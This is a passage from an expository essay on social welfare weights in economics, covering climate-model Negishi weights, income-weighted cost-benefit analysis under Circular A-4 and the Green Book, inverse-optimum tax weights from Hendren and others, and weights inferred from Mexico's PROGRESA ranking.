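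In the other run he gave Africa the same temperature damage function as the United States, and peak warming was again 3.00°C. This makes the 15% figure rather fragile, because it depends on how accurately one model estimates the damage in one region. Lang calls for better evidence on regional damages and abatement costs, and for tests in other models. The 21% figure has a broader basis, since it comes mostly from deeper cuts in rich and middle-income regions.

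The twelve regional averages also leave out income differences within each region. A Negishi weight belongs to a region, so a poor American gets the weight of the average American and a rich Nigerian gets that of the average African. Dennig and colleagues examined the effect of these differences by varying how damage is divided among income groups. In their illustration, one group earns 4,000 dollars a year, an equally large group earns 40,000, and climate change costs the two groups 2,200 dollars in total. If damage is proportional to income, the poor group loses 200 dollars, or 5% of its income. If damage is inversely proportional to income, it loses 2,000 dollars, or half its income.

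Dennig and colleagues applied these damage patterns within every region of RICE, with equal weights and a carbon price constrained to be uniform. When damage was proportional to income, the optimal price was close to the one RICE gives with no inequality within regions. When damage was inversely proportional to income, the price was about as high as the one RICE gives under the Stern Review's much lower discounting. Evidence on how damage is distributed is limited, but they read it as showing that the poor lose a larger share of their income than the rich.

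## Cost-benefit rules with income weights estimated from people's own choices

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also uses Negishi weights, though analysts rarely call them weights. Before a government builds a road or tightens a pollution limit, its economists put a dollar value on each effect and check whether the benefits exceed the costs. Where a benefit has no market price, they estimate people's willingness to pay for it. The traditional method then adds up the dollars regardless of who gains or loses them.

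### The Kaldor–Hicks test

The usual justification for adding up dollars is a test named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A project passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

Suppose a city must put a noisy freight depot in one of two neighbourhoods with equal populations. In the richer one, people earn twice the national median income and would each pay $400 to keep the depot away. In the poorer one, people earn half the median and would each pay $100. The test places the depot in the poorer neighbourhood, because the richer residents could pay the poorer ones $250 each and both groups would be better off than with the depot on the rich side. If no money changes hands, the poorer residents only get the noise. They may dislike it as much as the richer residents would, since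 they would pay a quarter as much to avoid it but also earn a quarter as much.

Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, show that passing the compensation test is equivalent to increasing a welfare function with Negishi weights. As in the climate models, such a function adds up dollars when changes are small, so it rises exactly when the winners gain more dollars than the losers lose. The equivalence fails for large changes, because they alter how much an extra dollar adds to each person's utility. Boadway and Bruce (1984) showed that the test can also mislead even by its own standard, because paying the compensation may change prices so much that the winners would have preferred the status quo.

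The results are most uncomfortable when a policy affects the risk of death. Economists infer the "value of a statistical life" from small trades between money and safety, such as the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people will each pay $1,100 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they will pay $11 million to prevent one expected death. Richer people will usually pay more for the same reduction. In 1995 a draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued a death in a developed country at ten times a death in a developing one. India's environment minister called this "absurd and discriminatory", and the panel did not accept the chapter's approach in its review.

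American agencies avoid this result by departing from the test. They assign the same value to preventing any American death, $11.8 million at the Department of Transportation in 2021, but count most other effects in unweighted dollars.

A uniform value can harm poor people when they pay for the protection themselves. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Bressler and Heal discuss, argues that the government should not make people pay $70 to remove a risk if they would choose to pay only $50. Income weights don't change this conclusion, because the same weight multiplies the person's cost and her benefit. They can change the result of a cost-benefit analysis when one income group benefits and another pays.

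### Equal weights on utility

The alternative starts from the same willingness to pay but gives everyone an equal Pareto weight. A person's marginal welfare weight is then simply her marginal utility. Analysts usually assume that marginal utility at income y is y^(−η). Here η, the elasticity of marginal utility, is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when income rises by 1%. Dividing by the marginal utility of someone on the median income m gives

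weight = (y/m)^(−η).

With η = 1.4, a dollar has a weight of 2^1.4 = 2.64 for a person on half the median income and 2^(−1.4) = 0.38 for a person on twice the median. The depot would then do $264 of weighted harm to each poorer resident and about $152 to each richer one, so it should go to the richer neighbourhood. If η were 1, the two harms would be equal at $200. If η were 0, every weight would be 1, which gives the Kaldor–Hicks total.

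Both methods rely on revealed preferences. A Kaldor–Hicks analyst observes that the richer residents would pay four times as much and takes this as the measure of harm. An analyst who uses income weights also considers other choices, such as those about saving and insurance, which indicate that $400 is a smaller sacrifice for the richer residents than $100 is for the poorer ones. Because the Kaldor–Hicks method counts all dollars equally, it gives richer people more influence over where the depot goes and so carries existing inequality into the objective. Income weights largely correct for this by giving more weight to a poorer person's dollar.

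### How economists estimate η

Saving is one source of evidence. A person who saves gives up consumption now to have more later, when she will be richer and an extra dollar will matter less to her. The faster her marginal utility falls, the less her saving responds to a higher interest rate. In the standard model, a one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate raises her consumption growth by 1/η percentage points, or about 0.7 points if η is 1.4.

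People reveal their attitudes to risk when they buy insurance, and these attitudes provide another estimate of η. If marginal utility falls with income, a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. Someone with an η of 1.4 who faces an even chance of earning $50,000 or $100,000 would accept a guaranteed income of about $69,000 instead, which is $6,000 less than the average.

Labour economists estimate η from how working hours respond to pay. A raise makes an hour's work pay more, but it also makes each further dollar less useful. Workers whose hours barely respond to a raise may therefore have a high η, or they may just find longer hours exhausting.

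Some of the evidence for η comes from surveys of people's incomes and life satisfaction. If every doubling of income raised reported satisfaction by the same amount, η would be 1. If η is 1.4, each doubling adds about three quarters as much satisfaction as the one before. Survey answers are not choices, so the evidence for η is only partly revealed preference.

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations, combined these kinds of evidence in a single estimate. OMB (2023) started with a survey by Daniel Acland and David Greenberg of 1,711 estimates from American and British data. It removed duplicates and left out estimates based on expert opinion or income tax schedules, because these may reflect views about what is fair. It also added three estimates of how the value of a statistical life varies with income, since that value should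 rise with income at about the same rate as marginal utility falls. The final 1,636 estimates, from 158 studies, gave a value of 1.37, which OMB rounded to 1.4.

OMB calls this value robust, and American studies alone give 1.42. But the figure rises to 1.50 without the three estimates based on the value of a statistical life. Three numbers among 1,636 could not move a simple average that far, so the pooling method must give them much more influence than their number suggests. Acland and Greenberg's main estimate was 1.6, and it rose to 1.8 when they used only studies of data on individuals or households. Few of these figures are near 1, so the direction of the weights is more certain than their size.

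### What the British and American governments adopted

British officials adopted income weights well before American officials did. OMB noted in 2023 that the British government had used such weights for two decades. The 2003 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, assumed an η of 1.0, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*. For distributional weights, the 2022 edition used an estimate of 1.3 from a study by Richard Layard and colleagues. Bressler and Heal report that the government endorsed the weights for measures with large effects on distribution.

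For discounting, the Treasury's guidance assumes an elasticity of marginal utility of income of 1.0, a choice that HM Treasury's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* revisited in 2026. The Treasury also published a new Green Book in February 2026, which *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance* (Dunton, 2026) reported was 40% shorter and included changes meant to balance investment better between regions. Regional balancing differs from income weighting because it can benefit a rich household in a neglected region.

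The American counterpart is Circular A-4. On 9 November 2023, OMB replaced the 2003 version with one that let agencies weight benefits and costs by income, using an η of 1.4. An agency could use the weighted total as its main estimate unless that total was less informative about welfare than the traditional one, but OMB expected it to publish the traditional total too.

| η | Source of the value | A dollar at half the median income | A dollar at twice the median income |
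|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kaldor–Hicks test | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | Green Book, 2003 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | Layard and colleagues, for the 2022 Green Book | 2.46 | 0.41 |
| 1.4 | Circular A-4, 2023 | 2.64 | 0.38 |
| 1.8 | Acland and Greenberg, micro-data studies only | 3.48 | 0.29 |

OMB told agencies not to apply the weights to the uniform value of a statistical life, reasoning that a uniform value already includes an income weight. This is only roughly right. Bressler and Heal cite a standard estimate that willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income. If so, a person on half the median income would pay half as much to avoid a risk, and each of her dollars would get a weight of 2.64. Preventing her death would then be worth 1.32 times as much as preventing the death of someone on the median income, whereas the uniform value treats the two as equal.

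The 2023 circular lasted about fifteen months. On 31 January 2025, President Trump directed the head of OMB to revoke it and reinstate the version of 17 September 2003 (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB rescinded the circular in February (Dudley, *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, 2025). Federal agencies then returned to the traditional approach, which counts a dollar equally for everyone apart from the uniform value of life. Supporters of the weights are still working on them, and in November 2025 the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) published a report arguing that they are feasible for many federal agencies and nonprofits, and possibly for some state and local governments.

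### Do choices about one's own money justify comparisons between people?

Most estimates of η describe how a person trades off her own money across time, risks or working hours. The weights use these estimates to compare different people. Several commenters on the draft circular objected that economists cannot make such comparisons, and one quoted Harsanyi, although he defended them.

The commenters are right that people's choices don't fix the scale of their utility. The richer resident would save, insure herself and work in exactly the same way if everything mattered about seven times as much to her. With η at 1.4, a dollar would then be worth as much to her as to the poorer resident, even though her income is four times as high, and adding up unweighted dollars would measure their total welfare correctly.

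OMB replies that analysts should assume people are similar unless there is evidence that they are not. Acland added in his comment that the assumption has to hold only on average between income groups, not for any two individuals. This seems reasonable. An analyst who adds up unweighted dollars also compares people. To call the total a measure of welfare, she has to assume that the rich get just enough extra utility from everything to offset their higher incomes, which is a much stranger assumption.

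However, OMB goes too far when it also describes the measurement of welfare as descriptive, since the measurement rests on that assumption of similarity. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center (2023) complained that such weights leave a value judgement "buried in the numbers", which is true, but unweighted totals do this too.

The formula uses annual income, so it would give a large weight to both a medical student and a retired surgeon if their incomes were low this year. OMB accepts that lifetime income would often be a better measure and that marginal utility depends on more than income, but it defends annual income as a workable approximation.

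Even if people are alike, a society might care more or less about inequality between people than individuals care about ups and downs in their own consumption. Anthoff and Emmerling (2016), in *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon*, see no theoretical reason for the two attitudes to match and report that empirical estimates of them differ greatly. Their welfare function therefore has separate parameters for inequality over time and inequality between regions. Setting the regional parameter to zero gives the traditional total, and setting it equal to the other parameter gives the usual equity weights. In their central estimate, the weights raise the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, measured in dollars to an American, by a factor of about 2.5, a smaller effect than earlier studies with a single parameter had found.

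Estimating the regional parameter requires different evidence. Anthoff and Emmerling suggest income tax schedules and altruistic giving, since these show how people value gains to others. OMB had excluded tax schedules from its estimate because they reflect views about fairness, but that is a reason to include them when the goal is to learn how a society compares one person's gain with another's.

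### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Other critics agree that a dollar matters more to the poor but think regulators should ignore this. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell have defended this view, arguing that regulations should maximize total resources and that taxes and transfers should then redistribute them.

The depot example shows the argument's appeal. Using income weights, the city would put the depot in the richer neighbourhood, at a cost of $400 per resident. Suppose it instead put the depot in the poorer neighbourhood, taxed each richer resident $250 and gave the money to the poorer residents. Richer residents would lose $250 instead of $400, and poorer residents would each receive $250 for noise they would have paid $100 to avoid, so everyone would be better off than under the weighted decision.

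The usual reply is that governments often don't make the transfer. Without the tax, the poorer residents lose $100 each and get nothing. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues, whom Bressler and Heal quote, argued in 1996 that analysts should ask whether compensation is likely instead of whether it is possible. Legislators may also be willing to help poor people through regulation but not through an equivalent tax, in which case the tax isn't available even if it is the better instrument.

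When the outcome depends on willingness to pay, the richer neighbourhood has the advantage in every dispute of this kind. This weakens a further argument for the test, that gains and losses even out over many projects, which would be plausible if each group were equally likely to win each time. For this reason, Zachary Liscow argues that the test tends to direct resources to the rich.

The reply is stronger for some policies than for others. Within one country, a government can at least adjust taxes to offset the effects of its regulations. Climate damage crosses borders, and Bressler and Heal point out that no world tax authority exists to compensate people in Niger for deaths that American emissions will cause decades from now. They conclude that income weights are the best method for climate policy, but accept that unweighted willingness to pay can be right for domestic policy when the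 same people pay and benefit or when compensation is likely.

Transfers have costs because taxes discourage work. Hicks acknowledged in 1939 that an economist should count any loss of output that the compensation causes, but the standard Kaldor–Hicks test leaves it out. An income-weighted analysis can make a similar mistake by counting the benefit of redistribution but ignoring that a regulation that consistently favours people with low incomes also reduces the reward for earning more. Nathaniel Hendren has since corrected the Kaldor–Hicks test to include the cost of making transfers through the tax system.

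## Tax schedules and the weights that would make them optimal

Hendren's correction uses weights that economists were already calculating for another purpose. Since James Mirrlees's 1971 work on optimal income taxation, most research in the field has started with a social welfare function and looked for the best tax schedule. The inverse-optimum method starts with a country's actual tax schedule and calculates the weights that would make it optimal. Because a government chooses its tax schedule, these weights can look like its own judgement of whose dollars matter most.

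### From a small tax cut to a welfare weight

Suppose 10,000 people earn close to $25,000, and the government cuts each one's tax by $10. If nobody changes how much they work, the cut costs $100,000. But a few people will adjust their earnings to get it. Say 15 people who earned $27,000 work less and drop to $25,000, while 5 who earned $23,000 work more and rise to $25,000. At a marginal tax rate of 30%, each person who drops pays $600 less tax and each person who rises pays $600 more. On balance the government loses another $6,000, so the cut costs about $106,000.

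The cut is still worth only about $100,000 to the people who get it. The 20 movers preferred their old earnings before the cut, so moving can make them at most $10 better off, or $200 between them. With a smaller cut, their gain would be a still smaller share of the total. This is an application of the envelope theorem: changes in behaviour affect what a small tax cut costs the government but have almost no effect on what it is worth to the recipients. The cost of giving one dollar of benefit to people with income y is therefore

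g(y) = 1 + FE(y),

where FE(y), the fiscal externality, is the revenue lost through changes in behaviour per dollar of tax cut. It is 0.06 in this example, and it is negative when the changes in behaviour bring in revenue.

To see why g(y) is also a welfare weight, let χ(y) be the value a planner places on an extra dollar for someone who earns y. Each dollar of revenue spent on people at that income gives them 1/g(y) dollars of benefit, which the planner values at χ(y)/g(y). If this ratio differed between incomes, the planner could do better by cutting taxes where it is high and raising them where it is low. Under the best schedule the ratio must be the same at every income, so χ(y) is proportional to g(y), and an analyst can infer the relative weights from the costs.

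If nobody responded to taxes, g(y) would be 1 at every income. Redistribution would cost nothing, so a planner who still left incomes unequal would have to value a dollar equally whoever received it, and the fitted weights would be Negishi weights. They differ only because redistribution changes behaviour. A planner who chooses to help people earning $25,000, even though giving them a dollar costs $1.06, must value a dollar more when it goes to them.

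### Hendren's estimates for the United States

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, estimated these costs from all American income tax returns for 2012. If we consider only people who already work and who earn a little more or less because of the tax cut, the cost is

g(y) = 1 − ε × τ/(1 − τ) × α(y).

Here τ is the marginal tax rate. The elasticity of taxable income, ε, is the percentage by which people raise their earnings when they can keep 1% more of each extra dollar. The last term, α(y), depends on the shape of the income distribution.

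A tax cut at income y gives people just below y a reason to earn more and people just above y a reason to earn less. Each person changes their earnings by some percentage, so the net effect depends on the total earned at each income level (the number of people there times their income). Where this total rises with income, people above y reduce their earnings by more than people below y increase theirs, so α(y) is negative and the government loses revenue. Where the total falls with income, α(y) is positive and the tax cut partly pays for itself.

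In the American data, α(y) rises from about −1 at the bottom to above 1.5 near the top, crossing zero at an income of about $43,000, around the 60th percentile. Giving a dollar to someone below that income therefore tends to cost more than a dollar, and giving one to someone above it tends to cost less. The value of ε affects the size of this difference but not its direction. For example, with an α of 1.5, an ε of 0.3 and a marginal tax rate of 40%, giving a dollar to a high earner costs 70 cents.

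Hendren adds another cost for people on the earned income tax credit, a subsidy to low earners. A more generous credit draws some people into work who then claim it, which makes an expansion about 9% more expensive. He uses an ε of 0.3 for most taxpayers and separate estimates for people on the credit.

In his main estimates, it costs the government about $1.15 to give a dollar to people at the bottom of the income distribution and about $0.65 to give one to people at the top. By changing the tax schedule, the government could therefore turn a dollar taken from the poor into $1.77 for the rich. The current schedule would be optimal for a planner who values a poor person's dollar 1.77 times as much as a rich person's.

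That is a mild preference compared with the income weights in cost-benefit analysis. The weights in the 2023 Circular A-4 would have moved the freight depot to the richer neighbourhood. Each richer resident would pay $400 to avoid the depot, and each poorer resident $100. Even with Hendren's most extreme weights, the harm comes to $260 for each richer resident and $115 for each poorer one, so the depot stays in the poorer neighbourhood.

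Hendren also used the weights to adjust economic growth for rising inequality. Average household income grew by about $18,300 between 1979 and 2012, but most of the gains went to people with high incomes. If the government had used taxes to spread the growth evenly, he estimates that each household would have gained about $15,000, because some of the growth would have been lost in redistribution. He concludes that the adjustment lowers measured growth by 15–20%. He also compared the United States with Austria and the Netherlands. Average income was about $2,000 higher in the United States, but by the same method, if it had used its tax schedule to distribute income as those countries do, people at every income level would have been worse off than their counterparts there.

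### The same weights per unit of utility

The same schedule can still favour the rich per unit of utility. Suppose again that a rich person consumes ten times as much as a poor person and that both have logarithmic utility. An extra dollar adds ten times as much to the poor person's utility as to the rich person's, but the planner values it only 1.77 times as much when it goes to the poor person. The rich person's Pareto weight must therefore be 10/1.77, or about 5.6, times the poor person's.

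| Weights | Value of a poor person's dollar, relative to a rich person's | Rich person's Pareto weight, relative to a poor person's |
|---|---|---|
| Negishi | 1 | 10 |
| Inverse-optimum, using Hendren's ratio | 1.77 | 5.6 |
| Equal Pareto weights | 10 | 1 |

By this measure, the American tax schedule lies between the climate models and equal treatment, but closer to the climate models. This illustration assumes that everyone has the same utility curve, that the value of consumption doesn't depend on how many hours a person works, that the two people are at the ends of Hendren's range, and that the gap is tenfold.

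If η is 1.4 rather than 1, the value for logarithmic utility, the rich person's Pareto weight is about 14 times the poor person's. The two weights are equal only if η is about 0.25, far below the estimates that governments use. The schedule can therefore be optimal for equal Pareto weights only if an extra dollar is worth nearly as much to the rich as to the poor, or if taxes discourage work much more than Hendren assumes.

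### Findings from Europe

Governments elsewhere have chosen very different tax schedules, and some of the weights fitted to them are hard to accept as anyone's values. Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, studied the French system of 1995. When they assumed a labour supply elasticity of 0.1, the weights were positive and fell as wages rose. With an elasticity of 0.5 and health insurance contributions counted as taxes, the weights were negative for roughly the richest 5%.

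A negative weight means the planner would give up revenue to make someone worse off. In the formula above, this happens when the tax rate is so high that reducing it would bring in more revenue. The government could then cut taxes for the rich and have money left over for everyone else. Bourguignon and Spadaro put the threshold for France at an elasticity of about 0.35, or 0.75 without the health contributions. They conclude that the French authorities either expected people to respond less than this or placed a negative value on the income of the rich. The authorities may also have set the rate too high by mistake.

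Before each Dutch national election, the major parties submit detailed tax and benefit plans to CPB, a non-partisan economic bureau, which publishes their likely effects. Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen (2016), in *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class*, fitted weights to the plans of four parties in the 2002 election, from the Socialist Party to the conservative-liberal VVD. As expected, the left-wing parties gave somewhat more weight to the poor and less to the rich. But every party gave people with middle incomes more weight than the poor, and no party's weights differed much from those implied by the existing system.

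The 2016 version also found slightly negative weights for the rich in every party's plan. The published version, *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017), describes these weights as close to zero. Both versions find a high weight on middle incomes, so the result is not only about heavy taxes on the rich.

*A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights* (Isaak and Jessen, 2023) calculates the weights for Germany more directly. It uses a model of how households choose their working hours, simulates giving an extra 100 euros to each percentile of the 2017 income distribution in turn, and calculates the total cost to the government. The weights were about 2.9 for the poorest percentile, 2.0 at the 10th percentile and just under 1 at the 20th. They rose slightly between the 25th and 35th percentiles before falling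 again. The dip before this rise probably occurs because helping the working poor draws some people into jobs, which lowers the cost to the government.

Isaak and Jessen also found that couples with middle incomes had higher weights than single people. A tax cut for such couples is expensive because second earners respond by working less. That cost is an easy explanation for the difference, and it would be odd to conclude instead that German society thinks couples deserve more.

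### When the weights exist

These studies use simplified models of how people respond to taxes. In *A general theory of inverse welfare functions*, Bergstrom and Dodds (2026) prove that some set of weights usually fits even a real tax code, with its sudden jumps in tax rates and many separate taxes. The main requirement is that government revenue responds smoothly to small changes in the schedule. This can hold even if individuals don't respond smoothly, for instance because they cluster just below a threshold or jump between part-time and full-time work. They also extend the result to cases where taxes affect wages or people's choices affect others.

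They define the fit locally, meaning that no small change to the schedule raises welfare under the fitted weights. A very different schedule might still be better by the same weights. If all the weights are positive, the schedule is Pareto efficient in this local sense. If some are negative, some reform would benefit everyone. In their simulations, making the model more realistic often changed the weights substantially, so a negative weight may come from an unrealistic model or from an inefficient schedule.

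The method can reject some tax systems, because there are typically no weights that would make a system optimal when the government taxes more kinds of choice than there are relevant differences between people. Suppose people differ only in earning ability, but the government taxes both earnings and savings. The analyst can choose only one weight for each level of ability, and those weights have to justify both taxes. Bergstrom and Dodds show that in a standard model of this kind, often no weights can justify a tax on savings, even for a government that wants to make some people worse off.

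### Whether the weights express society's values

The argument for treating the weights as society's values is that income tax is prominent and much debated. Economists are poorly placed to act as moral philosophers, and they might do better to learn their ethics from a long public debate than to assume a utility function. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016) take this argument seriously in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, and they test it by fitting weights to American income taxes from 1979 to 2010.

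Assuming an elasticity of 0.3, they found that the top 1% of earners had a weight above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, on a scale where the population average is 1. By contrast, under logarithmic utility with equal Pareto weights, a dollar to someone with the top group's average income of $1,364,000 in 2007 would be worth only 3.9% of a dollar to a family with the median income of $52,700.

Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude that at least one of three common beliefs is false: that the tax schedule reflects the public's will, that the public's idea of how much taxes discourage work is close to economists' estimates, and that society places very little weight on extra income for the rich.

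Mistaken beliefs about behaviour could account for the result, because the same tax rate can be optimal under very different welfare weights, depending on how strongly people respond to taxes. Lockwood and Weinzierl cite a calculation by Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez for a top marginal rate of 42.5%. If the elasticity is 0.25, the rate is optimal for a government that gives top earners a weight of 0.72. If the elasticity is 0.9, the same rate is optimal for a government that gives them no weight and seeks only to raise revenue from them. If such a government wrongly believes the elasticity is 0.9, an analyst who assumes 0.25 would mistakenly infer that it cares about top earners' welfare.

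There is little evidence that people held such beliefs. Official American estimates of the elasticity were low and stable throughout the period, although Lockwood and Weinzierl found no data on what the public thought. Even with an elasticity of 0.6, the top weight in 2010 would have been above 0.4.

Lockwood and Weinzierl found more evidence that tax policy differs from what the public wants. In opinion surveys, a large majority of Americans said that high earners should pay more, and only a minority thought that officials cared about or responded to the average citizen. This suggests that the fitted weights overstate the value the public places on the incomes of the rich. Lockwood and Weinzierl are cautious about this because the answers in their own new survey may have depended on what information people received. Still, the belief about the public's will looks like the easiest of the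 three to give up.

The Dutch results support the same conclusion. Zoutman and colleagues suggest several political reasons for the high weights on middle incomes. Parties compete for voters in the middle, who can form a coalition at the expense of both the rich and the poor. Parties that expect to govern together may also avoid proposals far from the existing system, and vested interests may block reforms. It is much more plausible that the Socialist Party started from the existing tax code and changed what it thought it could than that it valued a dollar to the middle class above a dollar to the working poor.

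The weights also change with the law. In 1986 Congress cut the top American rate on earned income from 50% to 28%, and the fitted weight on high earners rose sharply. Americans may have come to care more about the rich, or, as Lockwood and Weinzierl also consider, their values may have stayed the same and the reform expressed them better. Successful lobbying could also explain the change, and the fitted weights alone can't show which explanation is right.

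The choice of year also affects conclusions drawn from the weights. Using weights from after the reform, Lockwood and Weinzierl estimate that the unequal distribution of growth since 1980 cost the equivalent of 4.3% of total growth, well below Hendren's 15–20%. With weights from before the reform, their estimate is about three times as large.

### Judging a schedule by its own weights

It would be circular to evaluate a government's taxes using weights fitted to them, even if the government had set those taxes without lobbying or mistakes. The analyst has chosen the weights so that no small reform of the tax schedule counts as an improvement, just as climate modellers choose Negishi weights so that no transfer counts as one. The only exception is an inefficient schedule, where negative weights show that some reform would benefit everyone.

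For the 1986 reform, with ε at 0.3 and α at 1.5, the formula for g(y) gives high earners a weight of 0.55 at the old top rate of 50% and 0.83 at the new rate of 28%. If high earners had obtained the cut entirely through lobbying, an analyst who refitted the weights afterwards would still find that the new schedule was optimal and that society now cared more about high earners, so the objective would include the effect of their political influence.

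The reasoning is less circular when an analyst uses the weights to judge something other than taxes, such as a trade agreement or the site of a depot, because the analyst can then find reason to reject a policy. But if the tax schedule reflects unequal political influence, so will the analysis.

Bergstrom and Dodds describe a way to avoid the problem by comparing the inverse-optimum weights with society's own. If society's weight on people at some income is higher than the inverse-optimum weight, a small tax cut for them raises welfare, even after the government adjusts everyone's transfer to balance the budget. If society's weight is lower, taxes on them should rise. This comparison can be used to identify flaws in an efficient tax schedule, but it requires a separate source for society's weights.

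### Weights as prices

Hendren avoids much of this difficulty by treating the weights as prices. They measure what it costs to move a dollar of benefit from one income group to another through the tax system, and this cost does not depend on whether the existing schedule is admirable or corrupt. He takes up Stephen Coate's suggestion in 2000 that a system of "shadow prices" might convey the cost of redistribution between groups.

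On this reading, the weights extend the Kaldor–Hicks test. The extended test multiplies each group's gain or loss from a policy by g(y) and adds up the results. A positive total means the winners could compensate the losers through the tax system, even after counting the cost of changes in behaviour. If the total is negative, the government could make everyone better off by changing taxes than by adopting the policy. These results hold for small policies and don't depend on how much anyone cares about the poor, because one income group gets a higher weight than another when compensating it costs more.

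If the government doesn't make the tax changes, the losers still lose, as they do under the original test. Hendren acknowledges that his argument requires the transfers to take place. His growth figures also describe a hypothetical policy. The $15,000 is what each household would have gained if taxes had spread the growth evenly, which they did not. He sometimes calls this a measure of society's well-being, but the price reading doesn't support that claim.

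The income tax also can't target compensation precisely. A tax cut for low earners would go to everyone with a low income, including those who live nowhere near the depot. If people with the same income gain or lose different amounts, Hendren's test for whether everyone could benefit has to use the smallest gain, or the largest loss, at each income level. Many policies that pass when the test uses average gains and losses would then fail.

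The cost of transferring money through taxes also differs between countries. Hendren notes that the French estimates imply weights close to zero for top earners, so a French analyst would count their gains for much less than an American would. This difference is unsurprising if the weights describe costs, since a tax cut for the rich nearly pays for itself where their taxes are already very high, but it would need explaining if they described what the two countries value.

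### Weights chosen for fairness

In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2013) propose choosing marginal welfare weights directly from principles of fairness and then working out the taxes that follow. The weights can depend on facts that don't affect a person's utility, such as family background, and can leave out things that do, such as a strong taste for leisure, if society sees no reason to compensate people for them.

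One of their examples is equality of opportunity. Suppose society gives a weight of 1 to people from disadvantaged backgrounds and 0 to everyone else, on the grounds that they had to work harder to reach the same income. If half of the population but only a fifth of top earners come from such backgrounds, the average weight of top earners is 0.4 times the population average. The formula for g(y), solved for the tax rate, gives

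τ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + αε),

where G is this relative weight. With α at 1.5 and ε at 0.3, the top rate should be 57%. If social mobility improved until two fifths of top earners came from disadvantaged backgrounds, G would be 0.8 and the rate would fall to 31%.

Other principles lead to other weights. A society concerned with poverty could concentrate the weight on people below the poverty line. One that dislikes supporting "free loaders" could give little weight to people who live on benefits but would work without them. Saez and Stantcheva offer a way to state the principle openly before calculating the tax. They do not say which principle is right, and they take society's views as given without asking how politics would produce them.

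They also show that any schedule obtained this way from non-negative weights satisfies the conditions for an optimum under some set of ordinary Pareto weights. This is another reason to be careful when inferring values from a tax schedule. In the opportunity example, an analyst working backwards from the 57% rate would recover a weight of 0.4 for top earners, but she could not tell whether the government cared about disadvantaged backgrounds or thought that the rich benefit less from an extra dollar.

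Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that their method evaluates only small reforms and cannot rank two schedules that both satisfy the formula. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, Sher (2021) argues that judgements about small reforms add up to judgements about large ones, and that the resulting judgements contradict each other whenever the weights are not utilitarian. If so, a government could make a series of small reforms, each an improvement by the government's weights, and end up with the schedule it started from. Sher suggests that people who want to bring wider ethical values into tax policy may have to reconsider the Pareto principle, which Saez and Stantcheva had hoped to keep.

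## Welfare weights learned from Mexico's PROGRESA ranking

Tax schedules depend mainly on income, so the weights fitted to them mostly describe how a government treats rich and poor. Anti-poverty programmes choose between households on many other grounds, such as family size and education. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) extends the inverse-optimum method to such choices and applies it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid cash to poor families and ranked them by a poverty score. Indigenous households ranked well above comparable non-Indigenous households, which looks like evidence that the programme's designers cared about them more.

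But a group can also rank high because it gains more from the programme. Suppose a grant raises well-being by 3 units in family A and by 1 unit in family B, and officials put A first. If they are maximising a weighted sum, 3 times A's weight must be larger than B's weight, so A's weight could be any value above a third of B's, including one below B's. To narrow this down, an analyst needs to know how much each family benefits.

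### Estimating each household's benefit

The Mexican government launched PROGRESA in 1997. Families received an average of 197 pesos a month (about 20 dollars) on condition that they attended medical appointments or sent their children to school, and about 99% of them met the conditions. To decide which households in a poor village qualified, officials first classified them as poor or not poor by income per person. They then used a statistical procedure to predict that classification from characteristics such as household structure, indigenous language, occupation and housing materials. Villagers reviewed the list at meetings, and a few decisions were changed.

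The government introduced the programme in stages. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 chosen at random joined in the summer of 1998 and the other 186 joined in 2000. Björkegren and colleagues use a survey from November 1999 to compare the two groups. On average, the programme raised the logarithm of consumption per person by 0.149, or about 16%. It also reduced illness among young children by 0.165 days per child and had almost no effect on school attendance.

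Benefits vary widely around these averages, so the economists use a regression in which the programme's effect depends on income, ethnicity, the ages and sexes of household members, and other characteristics. The regression predicts each household's benefit on each of the three outcomes. Consumption rose considerably more in indigenous households than in others.

The main analysis covers 7,767 households with at least one child aged 5 or under and at least one aged 6 to 16. Nearly all of them would have received about the same transfer, so the analysis treats them as equally costly to help.

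### Fitting weights to the ranking

The second step is to find weights that would produce the observed ranking. The model values a grant to household i at

wᵢ × (β₁Δᵢ₁ + β₂Δᵢ₂ + β₃Δᵢ₃ + α).

The Δs are the predicted effects on log consumption, missed school days and sick days, and each β is the value of one unit of the corresponding effect. The term α is the value of giving a household the grant regardless of those effects, and the economists set it to 1 to fix the scale. The welfare weight wᵢ depends on the household's income and size and on its head's age, indigenous status and completion of middle school. It is a Pareto weight because it multiplies utility rather than pesos.

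No simple formula will reproduce the ranking exactly. The model therefore adds a random error to each household's value and calculates how probable the observed ranking is under different weights. It does this with an exploded logit, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The probability that the top-ranked household comes first is e raised to its value, divided by the sum of e raised to each household's value. The method then removes that household and repeats the calculation for second place among the rest, continuing down the list. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these probabilities.

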